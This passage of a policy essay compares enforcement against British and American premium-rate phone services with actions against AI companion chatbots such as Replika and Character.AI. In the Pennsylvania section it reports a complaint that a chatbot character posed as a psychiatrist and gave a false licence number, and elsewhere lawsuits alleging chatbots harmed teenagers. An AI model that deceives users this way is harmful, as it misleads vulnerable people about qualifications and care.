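PhonepayPlus responded by using its power to withhold a provider's money more often. It would do so from the start of an investigation if the provider looked unlikely to pay. The warning signs were a foreign address, missing accounts, poor credit, unpaid fines, or directors who had run another company that paid its fines late or not at all. The regulator would also suspend a provider's numbers once it had instructed lawyers to recover a debt. The registration scheme in its 2011 code went further by linking individuals, as well as companies, to their past breaches (Ofcom's *Approval of the PhonepayPlus Code of Practice (12th Edition)*).

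Some firms still did not pay. 2Communications left a £25,000 fine unpaid, claiming financial difficulties without evidence, so PhonepayPlus banned it from premium-rate services for two years or until it paid (Mobile Marketing Magazine's *Phonepay Plus Cracks Down on Text Scams*). Global Awareness had charged people up to £4.50 a week for links to adult videos they had not agreed to buy. The Phone-paid Services Authority fined it £650,000 in November 2017 and banned it for five years in February 2019 after it failed to comply with its penalties (SCL's *PSA bans two companies from phone-paid services market and issues further fines*, 2019). Such a ban is a weak threat to a company that has already taken customers' money and stopped trading.

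The fines the authority announced are a poor guide to what companies paid, because its accounts counted a fine as income as soon as a tribunal imposed it, whether or not the company could pay. In 2023/24 it imposed £1.11 million in fines and recorded £1.14 million in bad debts (Phone-paid Services Authority, 2025). Some of those debts may date from earlier years, so the figures do not prove that nobody paid. The amounts were also close in its last ten months, when it imposed £1.18 million and annulled £1.15 million. A levy on phone companies funded most of its work, so it could afford to pursue firms that would never pay.

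### Falling complaints and Ofcom's first cases

The authority recorded 33,610 complaints in 2015/16 and 1,630 in 2023/24, a fall of 95%. Ofcom took over on 1 February 2025 and received 159 complaints in its first full year, down from 800 the year before. Ofcom's *Annual Market Review for Phone-paid Services 2025/26* (2026) attributes part of this second drop to a new process for reporting complaints.

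Ofcom's own survey suggests that complaint numbers are a poor guide to how common problems are. Two in five people with a phone had paid for something through their phone bill in the past year, and a third of these customers had experienced a problem, most often spam messages. If those shares held for all of the roughly 56 million people in Britain aged 16 or over, about 7 million customers would have had a problem, at least 40,000 for every complaint Ofcom received. Fewer than a third of customers said they knew how or where to complain.

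The totals also cannot show whether chat lines improved, because all premium-rate calls, including directory enquiries, made up only 6% of phone-paid spending in 2025/26.

Ofcom inherited at least two open investigations from the Phone-paid Services Authority. The first, opened in January 2023, concerned S P Two, which ran a text service called DealAlerts. Ofcom closed it in May 2026 with a warning letter and no formal findings, partly because the company had already stopped charging for the service through phone bills (Ofcom's *Investigation into premium rate service provider S P Two Ltd* (2025)). In reply to a request for information, Ofcom said the second case, against SB7 Mobile, was still open in February 2026. Neither case concerned a chat line, and two investigations are too few to show whether Ofcom will be stricter than its predecessor.

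### Speed, size and collection compared

| Case | Time taken | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Miss Cleo companies, United States | 9 months from lawsuit to settlement | Companies agreed to pay $5 million, cancel about $500 million in bills and leave pay-per-call |
| Verity, United States | About 7 years from lawsuit to settlement | Defendants gave up $1.6 million and accepted a permanent ban |
| Global Awareness, Britain | 15 months from fine to ban | £650,000 fine, then a five-year ban |
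| S P Two, Britain | 40 months from opening to closure | Warning letter |

American cases moved quickly when the company settled and very slowly when it fought. Settling companies also agreed on a sum, which made it easier for the FTC to collect. British tribunals could fine a company without going to court or getting its agreement, but a company fined this way had a strong reason to disappear.

Britain's better idea was to have phone companies withhold a provider's revenue before its case ended. Suppose a provider expects to make £500,000 from a misleading service, thinks it has an even chance of a £250,000 fine, and knows that only a fifth of fines get paid. It would expect to pay £25,000 in fines, or 5% of its profit. If the phone company still has the £500,000 when the investigation opens, the provider can lose all of it. American courts could also freeze money, as in Verity, but only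 after the FTC had sued.

For most British fines, the published figures omit how much the provider earned from the breach, so it is impossible to tell whether a typical fine exceeded the profit. Measuring deterrence would also require knowing how many providers broke the rules and how many of those caught did so again. Neither country seems to have published this. The record supports the narrower claim that enforcement removed particular sellers and sometimes cancelled their customers' debts.

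### Italy's case against Replika

The first serious action against companion AI resembled BT's withdrawal of lines more than a fine. On 2 February 2023 the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, ordered Replika's maker, Luka, to stop processing Italian users' data. Replika asked new users for only a name, an email address and a gender, and did not block users who said they were children. Luka shut off access from Italy and, by the end of March, had added a page asking for a date of birth.

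In June 2023 the Garante agreed to lift the order if Luka met six conditions. One was a waiting period, which Luka set at 24 hours, so that a child the app had rejected could not immediately try again with an earlier birth date. Luka also proposed a paid romantic version for Italy, without sexual content, and argued that the customer's payment card would be a further check on age. American regulators had accepted the same argument in 1984.

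The Garante's *Provvedimento del 10 aprile 2025* (2025) reports that nearly two years later, its technicians found that a child could register with a false birthday, change it to the real one in the profile and keep using the app. Users could get around the waiting period with a private browser window and a different email address. The app asked users to confirm their age only if they stated plainly that they were under 18. These checks were weaker than the access code the FCC had required of sex lines in 1985, because nobody had to show any evidence of age.

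In May 2025 the Garante announced a €5 million fine and a separate investigation into how Luka trained its model. The fine equalled about 80,000 annual subscriptions at the $70 Replika had charged for its romantic features. Luka appealed, and the fine may be overturned, as OpenAI's reportedly was. The Court of Rome heard OpenAI's challenge to a €15 million Garante fine in March 2026 (Tribunale di Roma (2026)) and cancelled it, according to the company blog Beeble. Most of the changes Luka made resulted from the 2023 block, which took effect at once, more than two years before the fine.

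Britain has also started to act against companion sites, though only over pornography. In January 2026 Ofcom opened an Online Safety Act investigation into age checks at Novi, which runs an AI companion service.

### American inquiries and lawsuits

The FTC has studied companion chatbots but has not yet sued over them. In September 2025 it ordered Alphabet, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap, xAI and the parent company of Character.AI to explain how they design characters, protect children and make money from users' engagement. It used its power to carry out studies that "do not have a specific law enforcement purpose", so the inquiry cannot itself end in a penalty, though the answers could provide evidence for a later case. Luka, which makes Replika, was not on the list, although advocacy groups had sent the FTC a 67-page complaint about the chatbot.

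Families went to court sooner. The mother of Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida who had died by suicide, sued Character.AI in October 2024, and other families followed. Companies had settled five such cases by August 2026, according to *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules* (Mills, 2026). The companies included Character.AI and Google, which had licensed Character.AI's technology and hired its founders. They did not disclose the sums. OpenAI faces similar suits over teenagers who used ChatGPT (*Chatbot Developers Brace for Impending Wave of State Regulation*, Bloomberg Government, 2026).

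Character.AI announced in October 2025, without a court order, that it would end open-ended conversations for users under 18. The lawsuits probably contributed, but the FTC had begun an inquiry the month before and California had just passed its first companion chatbot law, so it is hard to attribute the decision to any one of them. Because the cases settled, no jury decided whether the chatbot had caused a death, and the next family to sue will have to argue that question from the beginning.

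The states moved more slowly. Illinois and several others began investigating Character.AI after the 2024 lawsuit, and the Texas Attorney General began investigating Character.AI and fourteen other companies over children's privacy and safety. In January 2026, Kentucky became the first state to sue over harm from a chatbot (Bloomberg Government, *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids' Chatbot Harm Suit*, 2026). The state accused Character.AI of exploiting children who could not tell real friends from artificial ones, and asked the court to forbid deceptive practices (Kentucky Lantern, *Kentucky attorney general's lawsuit says AI company 'preys' on youth*, 2026).

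Pennsylvania chose a narrower claim that is easier to prove. In May 2026 the state and its medical board accused Character.AI of practising medicine without a licence through "Emilie", a user-created character. According to the complaint, as summarised by the law firm Dechert, the character claimed to have practised psychiatry for seven years, offered to assess people and, when asked, gave a false Pennsylvania licence number. Users had interacted with Emilie more than 45,000 times by mid-April. The state is seeking an immediate order to stop the practice (Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Sued by Pennsylvania for Unlawful Medical Practice* (2026)).

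Regulators had treated the psychic lines in the same way, punishing false claims more readily than the exploitation of lonely people. A regulator can check a licence number in minutes, but to win on its broader claim, Kentucky must persuade a court that a chatbot's ordinary affection misled or harmed children.

Florida's attorney general has made the most ambitious request, asking a court to bar OpenAI from offering ChatGPT to minors at all and from developing models without safeguards set by outsiders, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*. His suit extends well beyond companionship, as it accuses the company of encouraging young people to commit crimes and violence.

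### Character.AI's bankruptcy

Fines are probably easier to collect from Google, Meta or ByteDance than from telephone providers, because these companies are not going to close and reopen under other names to avoid paying. Character.AI, however, went bankrupt while Kentucky and Pennsylvania were suing it. A state can generally continue a case that seeks an order against a bankrupt company, but it has to claim any money through the bankruptcy court, alongside the families and other creditors.

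The dispute then moved to the company's stored conversations. On 14 October, 40 attorneys general told the court that Character.AI's limits on minors were voluntary and incomplete, and that a buyer could reverse them (Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026)). In November, Oregon's attorney general announced that the states had secured an independent monitor to review any sale of user data (Nguyen (2026), in *Keeping Kids Safe*).

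Less than a week later, 42 attorneys general opposed the company's plan to auction the platform on 1 December. The sale would include the chat histories of more than 21 million American accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors (California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Asset Sale of Character.AI Amid Child Safety Concerns* (2026)). The states objected that nothing would require the buyer to protect the conversations (Duncan's *AG Rayfield Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character AI Users' Private Chats* (2026)). They also said that the company had promised never to sell this data.

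The only bidder the company had disclosed was set up a day before the company selected it, according to *Character.AI 'promised users they would never sell' data, AGs say* (Constantin, 2026). Investors often form a new company to make a purchase like this, so the date does not suggest dishonesty. But PhonepayPlus's checks would have found little, since a day-old company has no accounts, credit record or past breaches. Its owners might have such a record, which is why the British register covered individuals.

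Telephone regulators never faced a sale like this, because a chat line that closed left little behind except debts. Character.AI's most valuable asset may be the evidence of how it treated its users. A court protecting creditors has reason to seek a good price for that evidence, while the states want conditions that would lower the price.

In the settled cases, families could also pursue Google, which was in no danger of insolvency. The closest telephone equivalent would have been suing AT&T over Audio Enterprises' messages. Where a small companion company relies on a larger partner, making the partner share liability solves most of the problem of collecting damages. It would not help with an independent company that runs its own model and has spent its money on computing.

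### Penalties in the new laws

The newer laws set very different penalties, and some suit large companies much better than others.

| Law | Who enforces it | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 243 | Anyone injured by a violation | $1,000 per violation, or the actual loss if greater, plus legal costs |
| New York's first companion law | State attorney general | Up to $15,000 a day |
| EU data protection law | National authorities such as the Garante | Up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
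| EU AI Act's ban on manipulation | National authorities | Up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (lower for small firms) |
| Britain's Online Safety Act | Ofcom | Up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher |

A company that broke New York's first law every day for a year would owe up to about $5.5 million. That is roughly a month of Character.AI's revenue before its bankruptcy, but less than 20 minutes of Meta's revenue at its 2024 rate of about $164 billion a year. The FCC's $50,000 fine had the same defect, because a fixed sum that would ruin a small provider is negligible for a large one. A fine of seven per cent of turnover, by contrast, would cost Meta more than $11 billion.

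California lets users sue, so enforcement does not depend on a regulator having the time or the will to act. If Californians hold about 12% of Character.AI's 21 million American accounts, that is 2.5 million people. If one in a hundred of them won $1,000, the company would owe $25 million, or nearly five months' revenue. Few would sue alone over $1,000, so the threat depends on lawyers bringing claims together. Users must also be willing to describe their conversations in court. Michigan is considering a bill that both the attorney general and private individuals could enforce, according to the Future of Privacy Forum.

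Large companies can afford to contest their fines as well as pay them. OpenAI got its Italian fine overturned 16 months after the Garante imposed it, and even Verity, a far smaller business, kept the FTC in court for seven years. An AI companion can change completely during cases this long, so an order that takes effect while the appeal continues, as Italy's block on Replika did, may protect more users than a larger fine at the end.
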